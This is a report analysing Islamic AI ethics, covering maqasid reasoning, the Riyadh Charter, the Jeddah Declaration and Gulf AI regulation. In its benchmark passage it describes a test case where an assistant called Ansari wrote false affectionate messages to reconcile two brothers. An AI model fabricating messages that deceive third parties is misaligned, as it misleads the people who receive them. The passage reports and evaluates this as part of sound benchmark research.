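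On this account, the city holds images of its residents' faces in trust. It could not use the feed to collect parking fines or let its supplier train new products on it, even if the contract allowed both. Data-protection law often limits such reuse too, but trusteeship may also limit what residents can consent to. According to Helmy, the Tunisian Islamist leader Rachid al-Ghannouchi holds that God owns people's freedom and rights and that people, as trustees, may not give them up. On that view, a referendum in favour of the cameras would not settle whether the city may use them, because residents cannot give up rights that belong to God. That conclusion would be hard to reach from a list of principles that relies on informed consent.

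Trusteeship can also support using the cameras, since officials who could have found a kidnapped child and chose not to would have to answer for that. Trusteeship makes officials accountable for either choice but does not tell them which to make, so they still need one of the other methods to decide.

### Can the aims justify anything?

The more interests jurists recognise, the easier it is to find one that supports a given policy. Modern writers have lengthened the list. Helmy mentions one who counts 24 aims and another who counts more than 40.

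Helmy argues that Bin Bayyah, the chairman of the UAE Council for Fatwa, has used this freedom to defend authoritarian rule. Bin Bayyah said in a 2014 speech in Abu Dhabi that "the value of peace has priority over the value of rights", because people can secure more rights in peace than in war. Al-Ghannouchi had used the same aims to argue that resisting tyranny is a religious duty. A government that adopted Bin Bayyah's ranking could add protest organisers to the suspects' list in the name of peace. *A scientometric study of Maqasid al-shariah research* reports that other critics also accuse maqasid jurists of making arbitrary decisions and legitimising those in power.

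Defenders of the method could tighten it by adopting the limits set by the jurist al-Ghazali, who died in 1111. When scripture neither confirmed nor rejected a benefit, he accepted it only if it served the five aims, was certain and extended to all Muslims. Those limits would restrain a ruler who invents benefits. They would probably also rule out using cameras to search for a missing child, since nobody can be certain that the cameras will find the child and only one family gains directly.

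AbuTaleb and colleagues instead rely on training as the safeguard, and warn non-specialists not to draw conclusions from the balancing method on their own. But training alone cannot be enough, because Bin Bayyah is a specialist.

According to Helmy, the early twentieth-century reformer Rashid Rida thought that earlier jurists had tied public benefit closely to scripture because they feared rulers would abuse it, but that rulers had found compliant jurists anyway. Rida wanted a body of leading figures, including jurists, whose judgement would bind the ruler. Under a similar arrangement in the city, an independent panel might have to approve every name on the watch lists.

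Rida's answer is the most convincing. The aims are no vaguer than "national security" or "the public interest" in secular law, and in both cases the danger depends mainly on who applies them. But his solution fails if the ruler appoints the panel.

### Are these Western principles under other names?

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in the research archive of United Arab Emirates University, derives nine ethical requirements from the Prophet's example, including impartiality, safety, privacy, respect for intellectual property and environmental sustainability. Most of the nine could appear unchanged in a European guideline.

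According to Helmy, the historian Wael Hallaq charged, before the debate over AI, that modern reformers had restructured Islamic legal theory around public interest, leaving the law "nominally Islamic and fundamentally utilitarian".

Critics can cite face-recognition cameras as a good example. The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and locating suspects in serious crimes. A moderate maqasid scholar might take a similar position, but the Act does not rely on the Quran.

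Muslim ethicists can answer that they expect overlap. If God's law serves human welfare, other people who think carefully about welfare will often reach the same rules. They can add that Muslims may follow a rule more willingly when they recognise its source. This is a fair defence of the scholars' sincerity, but it is less useful to an official who already has the secular text and wants to know what to change.

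Some of this work gives officials something to change. The limits on AI fatwas, the Quranic standards of evidence and the claim that people cannot surrender their rights all depend on religious premises. Elmahjub and Qadir (2023) compare Islamic and Western approaches to self-driving cars in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, and discuss both what the approaches share and where they differ. A reader can test any such paper by deleting the religious terms and checking whether a duty disappears. Deleting them from *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* would leave its nine headings almost unchanged.

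### Do the ethicists know how the systems work?

Dr Zul's maxim implies that jurists should understand a technology before they rule on it. In *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, Fazal (2026) describes a South Asian mufti who first ruled that loudspeakers invalidated prayer, then later allowed them but discouraged their use. He also discusses Ghaly's term "co-muftis" for the biomedical scientists who now take part in religious rulings on subjects such as cloning and stem cells.

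*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* reports that most Islamic bioethics papers on brain death cite clinical criteria that doctors have since replaced. The paper recommends that scholarly bodies set up standing technical committees with access to machine-learning researchers.

Even AbuTaleb and colleagues, who insist on technical understanding, describe language models as next-word predictors built for plausibility rather than truth. This description fits the first stage of training better than the later stages, when developers also reward models for correct answers. An ethicist who does not know about the cameras' alert thresholds will miss the choice that determines how many innocent people the police stop.

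Some recent work is much more technical. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub et al., 2026) contains 718 test items drawn from 38 legal texts and seven schools of law. The best model answered only 68% correctly, and 21% of its answers contained fabrications, according to *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026). Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that better prompts will not be enough and that developers should train models on large collections of Islamic legal texts.

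Kadous and Olsen tested moral advice rather than legal knowledge. They built 140 dilemmas from a classical collection of Quranic verses and prophetic sayings on virtue. In each test, a simulated user described a problem and then pushed back against the model's answer, for instance by insisting that everyone says it is fine. Two other AI models judged whether the advice would improve or worsen the user's disposition, on a scale from −1 to +1. When the user did not mention being Muslim, GPT-5.5 scored +0.28 after the pushback and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored −0.26. When the user's faith was stated and the prompt included a one-page guide to good companionship, they scored +0.87 and +0.70. A page of instructions can apparently improve a model's moral advice considerably, though it cannot supply missing legal knowledge.

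In one of the scored dilemmas, a user wants to reconcile two brothers by falsely telling each that the other has said affectionate things. Ansari, an Islamic assistant built on Gemini, cited a genuine saying of the Prophet that allows benevolent untruths between people in conflict, and wrote the messages. The judges gave this response the lowest mark. Jurists disagree about how far the allowance extends, and some might side with Ansari, so the mark amounts to a ruling on a disputed point. The judges also predict an effect on users that nobody has measured in real people.

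### A public that does not share the faith

Several of these arguments appeal to religious belief. *Conscience after Code* holds that AI cannot replace a "morally formed conscience under divine guidance". An engineer who expects to answer to God may refuse to build an abusive system that the law allows. But an engineer who writes a city's face-matching software may have no such expectation, and some of the people it scans will not be Muslim.

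Kadous and Olsen classify 98 of their 140 dilemmas, including ones about envy, anger and broken trust, as universal rather than dependent on faith. Yet the judges score every answer against Islamic texts and give zero to competent advice that has no moral influence on the user. Many users, including Muslims, want that kind of advice from software.

Elmahjub's 2023 paper cites an essay by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that offers a way to handle this in lawmaking. Habermas argued that citizens may use religious reasons in public debate, but that the state must justify its laws in language accessible to everyone. The rule that the cameras delete non-matching faces meets this standard easily, because anyone can understand why it protects people. The argument that residents may not vote away their privacy because it belongs to God has to be restated as one about inalienable rights, which secular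 constitutions already contain. Restating an Islamic argument this way makes it easier for a mixed public to accept, but removes much of what made it distinctively Islamic.

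## The Riyadh Charter and the Jeddah Declaration

Two intergovernmental bodies have tried to write AI principles that are openly Islamic but also acceptable to people of other faiths. The OIC's human rights commission issued the Jeddah Declaration in July 2024, and ICESCO launched the Riyadh Charter two months later. Neither text is legally binding, so their effect depends on how governments use them.

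An AI charter can be Islamic in a weak sense, because Muslim-majority states issued it, or in a strong sense, because Islamic reasoning led to its rules. Knowing that a charter is Islamic in the weak sense reveals little about its content. The Arab League's educational and cultural organisation, ALECSO (2025), has its own AI ethics charter, which covers education, science and culture, as ICESCO's does. Many governments belong to both organisations, so they have one charter for the Arab world and another for the Islamic world, each labelled according to the organisation that wrote it.

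The announcements of the Riyadh Charter left unclear whether "Islamic" referred to the religion or to a region. A press release in The Manila Times (2024) promised a framework in line with "Islamic values and principles", while ICESCO (2024) referred to the values and ethics "of the Islamic world", a region where many people are not Muslim and where a custom may be widespread without any basis in Islamic law.

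Applying the three tests for state rules, which cover a text's sources, drafters and new content, can settle the matter better than relying on its label.

### How ICESCO wrote the Charter

At a meeting in Rabat in December 2022, ICESCO's Executive Council adopted an outline for a charter on AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and told the organisation to write the full text. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), written for a conference of education ministers, describes the work that followed.

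According to ICESCO's *IWAIC Regional Workshop Asia & Middle East Regions* (2024), an outside expert and ICESCO's specialists began work on the Charter by comparing existing international texts and member states' codes. ICESCO praised Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates for tying their principles to a governance framework, and wanted its Charter to do the same. In September 2023, experts in AI, forecasting and policy worked through scenarios of how AI might change education, science and culture. The Executive Council reviewed progress in Jeddah in 2024 and stressed that the Charter should align with other international documents.

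Participants from 23 member states discussed the project in Muscat on 2 and 3 July 2024. A second workshop, for Africa and Latin America, ended in Rabat on 30 August. ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, launched the Charter in Riyadh twelve days later, on 11 September, so the drafters had probably settled most of the text before the African participants met.

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) hosted the Charter's launch. ICESCO credits SDAIA with an "invaluable contribution" to finalising the text but does not specify which passages it wrote or changed. *The Journal of Social Encounters* lists both organisations as authors in its version, *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

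Religious scholars played a much smaller part. At the launch, AlMalik thanked an Omani and a Moroccan university, the Saudi national commission for education, culture and science, and experts from member states, but no council of jurists. He belongs to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, but its council heard him present the Charter only in May 2025 (ICESCO, 2025), after governments had approved it.

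ICESCO's Executive Council endorsed the Riyadh Charter in Tunis on 26 February 2025 (ICESCO, 2025). All 53 member states approved it, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). The 2022 mandate also required ICESCO to submit the Charter to its General Conference, but no record of a vote there has been found.

On 15 December 2025, ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to "adopt and implement" the Charter (ICESCO, 2025). MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Partner to Implement Riyadh Charter on AI* describes the aim as a unified framework across ICESCO's 53 member states. But only the two bodies that had launched the Charter signed the agreement, so no other government took on any obligations.

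The Charter is easy to confuse with the Riyadh Declaration of December 2024, which is a separate document. The declaration, from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT, 2024), covers subjects including data protection, disinformation and children's safety online.

### Three complaints about other charters

ICESCO knew that the world already had plenty of AI charters. It justified another by pointing to three weaknesses in the existing ones:

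- They present their principles as universal but ignore differences between societies and cultures.
- They try to cover every sector, which makes them general and abstract.
- They do not distinguish public institutions' use of AI from commercial and private use.

It answers the first complaint with what it calls a "local universal", a set of principles that fits the culture and morals of the Islamic world but also makes sense to everyone else. This is possible if people share a principle but differ over how much is at stake. Almost anyone would object to a chatbot that invents quotations, but for a Muslim the offence is much more serious when it invents a saying of the Prophet, because believers may act on it as religious guidance.

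ICESCO responded to the second complaint by limiting itself to its own fields and asking when it is ethical to use AI to produce, transmit and share knowledge. That question is usefully narrow, but the principles ICESCO then listed, such as fairness and human dignity, are as general as those in the texts it criticised.

The third complaint is the most important for citizens. A family that depends on state benefits cannot switch to another government's software the way a customer who distrusts a bank's chatbot can switch banks. ICESCO promised guidelines that would vary with the type of user and the place of use. Yet when it described its approach again in the same document, it repeated only the first two aims.

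ICESCO's most original proposal is a principle of "truth and authenticity", which requires AI to add to human knowledge and protect the integrity of intellectual work. The principle is meant to go further than transparency, which requires a developer to disclose that a system is AI, and explainability, which requires an account of how the system reached its answer. A chatbot could meet both of those requirements and still give a student a false history of the Abbasid caliphate.

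The second half of the name is ambiguous. ICESCO's English report of AlMalik's speech gives the name as "truth and originality", while Gulf Times' *ISESCO announces launch of Riyadh Charter on ethics of artificial intelligence* gives it as "truth and authenticity". The Arabic word *asala* can mean either. A forged manuscript lacks authenticity, while a plagiarised thesis lacks originality, and AlMalik did mention AI's threat to original research.

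Hadith scholars have long judged reports about the Prophet by examining the people who transmitted them, which is an obvious model for checking an AI system's sources. ICESCO's explanation of the principle does not use this model or cite any verse or prophetic saying. It also does not set an acceptable error rate or specify who decides what is true when scholars disagree.

### The principles line by line

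ICESCO applies its principles to AI systems, people and institutions. The table compares the list ICESCO gave education ministers in October 2024 with three others. SDAIA's national list has seven principles, which Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* explains one by one. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has ten principles and four underlying values. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its five principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. "Partly" means a text covers some of the idea under another heading.

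| ICESCO, 2024 | SDAIA | UNESCO | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to society's needs | Partly: social and environmental benefits | Partly: proportionality | Partly: inclusive growth and well-being |
| Resilience | Reliability and safety | Partly: adaptive governance | Robustness, security and safety |
| Precautionary prudence | Partly: reliability and safety | Proportionality and do no harm | Partly: robustness, security and safety |
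| Human dignity | Humanity | One of the four values | Human rights and democratic values |
| Fairness | Fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness, under human rights |
| Well-being | Social and environmental benefits | Partly: the four values | Inclusive growth and well-being |
| Solidarity | No | Partly: just and interconnected societies | No |
| Wisdom | No | No | No |
| Responsibility and accountability | Accountability and responsibility | Responsibility and accountability | Accountability |
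| Competence | No | Partly: awareness and literacy | Partly: advice to governments on skills |
| Reliability of developers and users | No | No | No |
| Human control | Partly: humanity | Human oversight and determination | Human oversight, under human rights |
| Redress and compensation | Partly: accountability | Partly: policy advice on redress | Partly: people can challenge outputs |
| Truth and authenticity | No | Partly: policy advice on disinformation | Partly: 2024 text on misinformation |
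| Not listed | Privacy and security | Privacy; safety and security | Privacy, under human rights |
| Not listed | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Not listed | Environmental benefits | Sustainability | Sustainable development |

Some of the less familiar items come from other secular texts. Solidarity and prudence are principles of the 2018 Montreal Declaration, and competence is a principle of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE. ICESCO names both documents among its inspirations.

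The rest of the list calls for truth and authenticity, and for the people who build and use AI to be wise and reliable. These last two resemble the argument of Muslim virtue ethicists that rules cannot replace good character. But Greek philosophers also prized wisdom, and ICESCO does not explain how to check for it. The omission of privacy and transparency from the list matters less than it appears to, since AlMalik mentioned privacy at the launch and ICESCO names transparency elsewhere as a shared value.

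In December 2025, ICESCO gave a different list when it announced that its work with SDAIA would rest on seven principles. These are the same seven as the Saudi national list in the table's SDAIA column. Apart from the order, the only change from Baker McKenzie's list is that "fairness" has become "integrity and fairness". Wisdom, solidarity, compensation, and truth and authenticity are missing. ICESCO wrote that the principles "include" these seven, so the others may still be in the Charter, but they are not part of the announced programme for implementing it.

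The Saudi list is older than the Charter. SDAIA released the first version of its principles in August 2022, four months before ICESCO received its mandate. Saudi Gazette reported that SDAIA had drawn them up after analysing global and domestic standards. SDAIA also used the OECD's scheme directly in its April 2024 guide to AI ethics for executives, which has five principles with headings almost identical to the OECD's.

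The Islamic justification for the seven principles became more explicit later. In Baker McKenzie's summary of the 2023 version, the principle of humanity rests on human rights and "cultural values". Saudi Arabia's AI risk framework of April 2026 derives the same seven principles from Islamic values such as justice, human dignity and doing no harm, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. Because the principles themselves did not change, the later justification is weak evidence that Islamic reasoning produced them, though Saudi officials may sincerely see them as Islamic.

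### The Jeddah Declaration

The OIC's Independent Permanent Human Rights Commission, an advisory body of experts, gave governments more specific instructions than ICESCO did. It issued the 33-paragraph *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) after a debate with officials and outside specialists.

The commission began with trusteeship, describing free will and intelligence as God's gifts to humans, his vicegerents on earth, for the "promotion of virtue and prevention of vice", a duty set out in the Quran. It called these ideas key principles for regulating AI but did not derive any particular rule from them. It took its definition of AI from a Stanford University study and its classification of AI systems from a standard American textbook. It relied on international human rights law for most of the duties it proposed.

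Much of the list also appears in UNESCO and OECD guidance, including privacy, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, sustainable development and AI literacy. But the commission was tougher on governments than SDAIA's principles are. It called face recognition a threat to privacy and told governments to stop using AI systems that do not comply with human rights law. It also asked OIC states to consider independent national bodies that could audit AI systems, hold violators to account and compensate or otherwise help victims. According to Baker McKenzie, the Saudi principles let SDAIA itself measure how well organisations comply.

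The commission's clauses on family and sexuality have no counterpart in the UNESCO or OECD principles. The commission urged OIC states to defend their common opposition to "sexual orientation and gender identity" in talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and to protect children from comprehensive sexuality education. It warned that online health services could help women end pregnancies at home, outside the control of families and national authorities. It wanted AI-based family counselling to reinforce family values in line with Islamic principles.

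These clauses come partly from religion, but not only from Islam. One of the commission's expert panellists was the president of Family Watch International, an American group that campaigns against comprehensive sexuality education. The commission proposed alliances with other countries that share such values, and many conservative Christians would support its position.

The commission also called for a global research fund and for AI technology on concessional terms, requests that reflect the interests of poorer countries in general. It raised concerns about AI systems' bias against Muslim minorities in Western countries, an issue that is particular to Muslims but does not depend on Islamic law.

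The Jeddah Declaration passes more of the three tests than the Riyadh Charter does. It invokes specific Quranic ideas and contains instructions that secular models lack. An official of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy also sat on the panel, although the commission did not record whether jurists helped write the text. Removing the opening paragraph on vicegerency would not affect the proposed audit bodies, but the clauses on the family include instructions to diplomats and health regulators that would be lost if those clauses were cut.

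The commission asked the academy to lead a study of AI in Islamic law. The academy issued its ruling ten months later, though it may have planned to do so anyway. ICESCO listed the declaration among the documents that inspired the Riyadh Charter. No resolution in which OIC foreign ministers adopted the declaration has been found, so it is expert advice rather than a position of the 57 member states.

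### From principles to practice

At the launch of the Charter, AlMalik announced a committee to monitor AI and advise policymakers. He also promised a consortium to help member states build digital infrastructure, and a programme with SDAIA to train 25,000 young people. ICESCO's recommendations added an annual conference of ministers. Its announcement of the December 2025 agreement mentions training in general terms, but not the number of people trained or the committee.

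The most concrete tool so far is the Islamic World AI Index. At its launch in Baku, SDAIA spokesperson Majid Al-Shehri said the index would turn the Charter's principles into indicators, standards and roadmaps for judging countries' readiness to adopt AI and their progress in doing so, according to Leaders MENA. No scores or rankings from the index have been found.

Being ready to adopt AI is different from using it ethically. A government could raise its readiness by building data centres and training programmers while giving people no way to contest an automated decision. To measure the principle of accountability, the index would have to include data such as how many people appealed when they were refused benefits and how many of those appeals a human official reviewed. Governments would often have to supply these figures themselves, and those with the worst records would have the most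 reason to withhold them. If SDAIA helps choose the indicators, it will be helping to assess its own government.

A citation in national rules would be better evidence of influence. Saudi Arabia is the most likely place to find one, because SDAIA helped to finish the Charter and wrote the 2026 risk framework. Gowling WLG's detailed account of that framework covers its Islamic values and its seven principles but does not mention the Charter. No citation in another state's rules has turned up either. Adopting the seven principles would not clearly show that a government had followed the Charter, since it could have taken most of them from UNESCO, the OECD or SDAIA.

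### Religious authority or practical help?

The history of the seven principles supports the criticism that such texts lend religious authority to state policy. A Saudi agency adopted the list after studying global standards. Three years later ICESCO presented the same list as the basis for AI governance in the Islamic world, and the Saudi government then grounded it in Islamic values at home. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, counts the Charter among the international achievements that grew out of the kingdom's early support for UNESCO's recommendation. This account matches the Charter's origins but fits poorly with ICESCO's justification for it, which cited the failings of international texts.

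The religious label could make the policy harder to criticise. Baker McKenzie describes the privacy principle as protecting the data that an AI system collects and keeping it confidential. A police force could comply by encrypting every recording from a city's cameras, without having to justify filming everyone. A resident who objected would be criticising a system that met principles the government calls Islamic. The Jeddah Declaration's warning about face recognition would be more useful to that resident than the seven principles. But no evidence so far shows that a government has used the Charter to silence a critic, and the Charter's lack of legal force limits the damage it could do.

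Defenders of shared texts can reply that many governments lack the staff to write their own. ICESCO found that the laws of some member states do not protect people adequately as AI changes. A small education ministry buying exam-marking software could take the principle of redress from ICESCO's 2024 list and require the supplier to let students appeal to a teacher. Parents and religious leaders might also accept a charter from an Islamic organisation more readily than one from Paris.

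ICESCO has supported its case with a forecast that the Islamic world will receive only 2% of AI's global benefits by 2030. The forecast comes from a 2018 study by the consultancy PwC, which covered the Middle East and therefore left out Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. ICESCO has since acknowledged that the projection is out of date, but many member states do have a shortage of expertise.

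But another list of principles does little to relieve that shortage, because the same ministries have had UNESCO's recommendation since 193 countries endorsed it in November 2021. A ministry with three officials would gain more from trained inspectors or a model contract. Saudi Arabia also promotes the UNESCO recommendation. It hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in September 2026 and issued a joint statement with the organisation, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reports.

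The Charter could add most through the principles in its 2024 list that the Saudi list lacked. A government that accepted the principle of truth and authenticity would have to apply it to AI-made images on state television as well as to students' essays. A principle of compensation would give people a claim against a ministry whose software wrongly cut off their benefits. Neither principle was among the seven that ICESCO and SDAIA chose to put into practice.

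## How Gulf states govern AI

The Riyadh Charter is not binding, so each government that approved it still decides what companies and officials must do about AI. The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is a bloc of six monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. GCC governments have mostly avoided a general statute like the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and lets regulators fine companies that break the rules. They rely instead on national strategies, state investment and ethical principles that carry no penalty.

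State investment can partly substitute for regulation. Abu Dhabi backs G42, the company developing a huge computing cluster in the emirate, and the Saudi government backs Humain, as Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. A government can tell a company it funds to turn away a customer or hire a security auditor without passing a law. But outsiders rarely see such instructions and can't ask a court to enforce them. This approach also doesn't apply to foreign developers whose chatbots people in Riyadh use.

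### What the six strategies have in common

Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, compared one national AI document from each of the six states, dated between 2018 and 2024. They also read privacy laws, cybersecurity laws and policy statements up to January 2025. Two of the researchers coded the documents against a fixed list of themes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

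The study found "soft regulation" across the region. GCC governments issued four AI strategies and guidelines in 2024 but added only one AI provision to their laws. The UAE had gone furthest in backing its plans with money and political support, while Oman and Kuwait had plans but little drive to carry them out. Officials in the UAE and Saudi Arabia consulted companies and universities, but civil society groups had little say in any of the six GCC states.

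Albous and colleagues also counted how many of the six documents mention each ethical principle. All six mention privacy, five mention accountability, five transparency and four fairness. Human oversight and safety each appear in only three. The researchers then scored each principle as ln(6/n), where n is the number of documents that mention it. Privacy scores ln(6/6), or 0, and "benefit to humanity", which appears only in Qatar's strategy, scores ln(6/1), or about 1.79. The score measures how unusual a principle is, not how seriously a government takes it.

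Counting strategies alone can also mislead. Saudi Arabia's strategy is one of the three without a safety principle, yet SDAIA, the Saudi AI authority, separately published seven principles that include "reliability and safety". The study lists Bahrain among the states with a comprehensive strategy but elsewhere describes it as lacking one. It also treats a strong data protection law as a sign that a government welcomes outside participation, but a government can protect customers from companies and still ignore its critics. These points don't affect the study's main finding, which rests on the small number of binding provisions.

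### The United Arab Emirates

The Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications leads AI policy in the UAE, alongside an AI Council. Under its national strategy, the country aims to become a world leader in AI by 2031. The government has founded a university for AI research and supported Jais, a language model trained on Arabic and English.

*The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the government's ethical position in twelve principles, including safety, privacy, transparency and human oversight. Under the safety principle, the government "encourages" developers to modify or remove systems that pose risks. The charter's official summary lists no penalty for developers that refuse.

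Two UAE federal laws from 2021, on data protection and cybercrime, impose firmer duties on companies. In September 2023, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial laws, added Regulation 10, which covers personal data processed by AI and other autonomous systems. Albous and colleagues describe it as the first rule of its kind in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

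In December 2026 the UAE issued a binding AI law for part of the state itself, described by Al Amir in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. The decree-law lets federal bodies use AI to perform their legal functions and make decisions, without first amending the separate law that governs each body. In return, they must:

- assess and classify a system's risks before and during its use;
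- provide human oversight in proportion to the risks and the system's autonomy;
- tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision that has legal consequences for them;
- respect people's existing rights to complain, object and seek a review.

AI may analyse a case and recommend an outcome, but it may not exercise discretion that the law gives to a federal body. Software could presumably reject a licence application that lacks a required certificate, but an official would have to judge whether the applicant is trustworthy. The distinction between recommending and deciding weakens if the official approves 300 recommendations a day without reading the files. The Cabinet has not yet written the general regulations, which could set standards for such cases.

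The decree-law covers only federal bodies. It does not cover private companies or, apparently, the governments of the seven emirates, which run many of their own services, including Dubai's police. The federal government will soon have far more AI to supervise. On 25 November the Cabinet reviewed plans for Mira, an AI assistant that should be available from March 2027 to everyone who uses government services. It also endorsed FedAI, a national infrastructure for building and running such assistants.

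### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is involved in most Saudi AI policy. A royal decree created the authority in August 2019, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to InDiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom’s rise in global AI governance bodies*. It carries out the national AI strategy, writes ethical guidance and enforces the data protection law.

Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law and has announced no formal process for passing one, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The Saudi Data and AI Authority's (SDAIA) guideline on generative AI is not binding. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* calls SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles, finalized in September 2023, the kingdom's first "AI legal framework", though they carry no penalties.

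The main binding text is the Personal Data Protection Law, which the king amended by decree in March 2023. As of 7 December 2026, SDAIA was still developing a wider national framework for personal data, according to Arab News' *AI watchdog building a national framework to protect personal data* (2026).

Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and Saudi agencies have since produced AI documents quickly (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy*, 2026). The communications regulator wrote a guide to help technology companies adopt AI, including AI agents (*CST Publishes the Awareness Guide for AI Adoption in Technology Companies*). The National Cybersecurity Authority (2026) consulted on AI security guidelines and on a separate document setting penalties for cybersecurity violations.

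SDAIA's National AI Risk Management Framework gives agencies and companies a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks. It dates from April 2026, but the Saudi press reported its launch in July (Arab News, *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption*, 2026) and again in September (Elshaeri, *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, 2026). The July report calls it a guide and a "national reference", which suggests that agencies and companies need not follow it.

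SDAIA's Responsible AI Policy could have more effect. The authority consulted on a draft from 3 April to 3 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*. The draft covered government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom. Developers would have to design systems for privacy, transparency and safety, and organisations would need internal governance structures. Digital Policy Alert also lists a registration requirement for private companies.

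DGA Group's July list marks several documents as drafts but not this one, so SDAIA had probably finalised it by then. Officials can check much more easily whether a company has registered than whether it is "fair". But the duty to register will have little force unless SDAIA can penalise companies that ignore it.

### Data under a foreign state's law

Saudi Arabia has drafted one statute with AI in its name, the Global AI Hub Law, which is about data centres. The lawyer Nick O'Connell points out in *KSA* that the draft mentions AI only in its title. The communications regulator opened a consultation on the draft on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

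The Saudi draft would introduce "data embassies", which are data centres in one country that operate under another country's law. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. That embassy gave Estonia a safe copy of essential state records in case an attack destroyed its systems at home. The Saudi version would be open to businesses as well as governments.

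DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three types of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub by itself. A separate operator would run an extended hub under an arrangement with the foreign government. In a virtual hub, a service provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state.

If a German insurer kept its customers' records in a virtual hub outside Riyadh, German law would decide who could read them, so Saudi police could not rely on a Saudi court order alone. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* compares the arrangement to a physical embassy. The comparison is limited because the insurer would still depend on Saudi electricity, cables and guards, and have to trust the Saudi government to honor the arrangement in a crisis.

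Analysts and industry insiders cited by Computer Weekly said the draft was also meant to help the kingdom obtain American AI chips that were then under export restrictions. They expected it to help because foreign companies could operate the chips under their own country's law. In May 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply a first 18,000 chips, although the law had not passed. Saudi Arabia has still not enacted it, according to CMS.

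The proposal fits awkwardly with Saudi Arabia's Basic Law, which places all state laws under the Quran and the Sunnah. Foreign law could allow a hub to store material that a Saudi court would consider blasphemous. Jurists might defend this by comparing it to the safe-conduct that classical Islamic law gave to visiting foreigners. But the published case for the proposal is commercial, that it would attract foreign governments and companies that want computing power.

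### Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman

An AI Committee leads AI governance in Qatar. The national strategy covers education, data access, employment, business, research and ethics. Qatar's data protection law dates from 2016, earlier than those of its neighbours, and its National Cyber Security Agency has issued guidelines on adopting AI securely. By January 2025 the government had built AI into public services such as Metrash, an app for government transactions, but Albous and colleagues found that Qatar still needed a comprehensive legal framework for AI ethics.

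Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman had done less by then to turn their plans into rules. Bahrain's Information and eGovernment Authority leads its AI policy, and the country has had a data protection law since 2019. Its AI document is unusually firm on human control: "Humans should always be in control of AI systems and their use." In Oman, the Ministry of Transport, Communications and Information Technology is responsible for AI. Oman has had a data protection law since 2022, but its AI strategy lacked measurable goals and clear roles for those meant to carry it out. Kuwait's communications regulator issued a data privacy regulation in 2024, but it covers only telecoms and IT service providers, so a ministry could feed citizens' records into an AI system without breaking it.

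### American conditions on chips

The United States sets the strictest rules on Gulf data centres. It controls exports of its most advanced AI chips, partly to keep them from China, so Gulf companies that want these chips in large numbers must accept American conditions.

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American partners. In its November 2025 *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Department of Commerce approved the first large chip purchases by G42 and Humain. News reports often give figures that combine such approvals with companies' own plans.

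| Date | Buyer | Status | Nvidia chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Saudi Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain | Deal with Nvidia | 18,000 at first | Computer Weekly |
| November 2025 | G42 | US approval | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | US Department of Commerce |
| November 2025 | Humain | US approval | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | US Department of Commerce |
| November 2025 | Humain | Company plan | 600,000 | Hancock |
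| October 2026 | Humain | Plan with Nvidia | About 27,000, in phases | Hancock |

The United States approved about 6% of the chips Humain planned to buy. Humain's October plan included 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 would use roughly a tenth of Stargate UAE's planned one gigawatt of capacity. Both companies needed further American approvals to reach the size they had announced.

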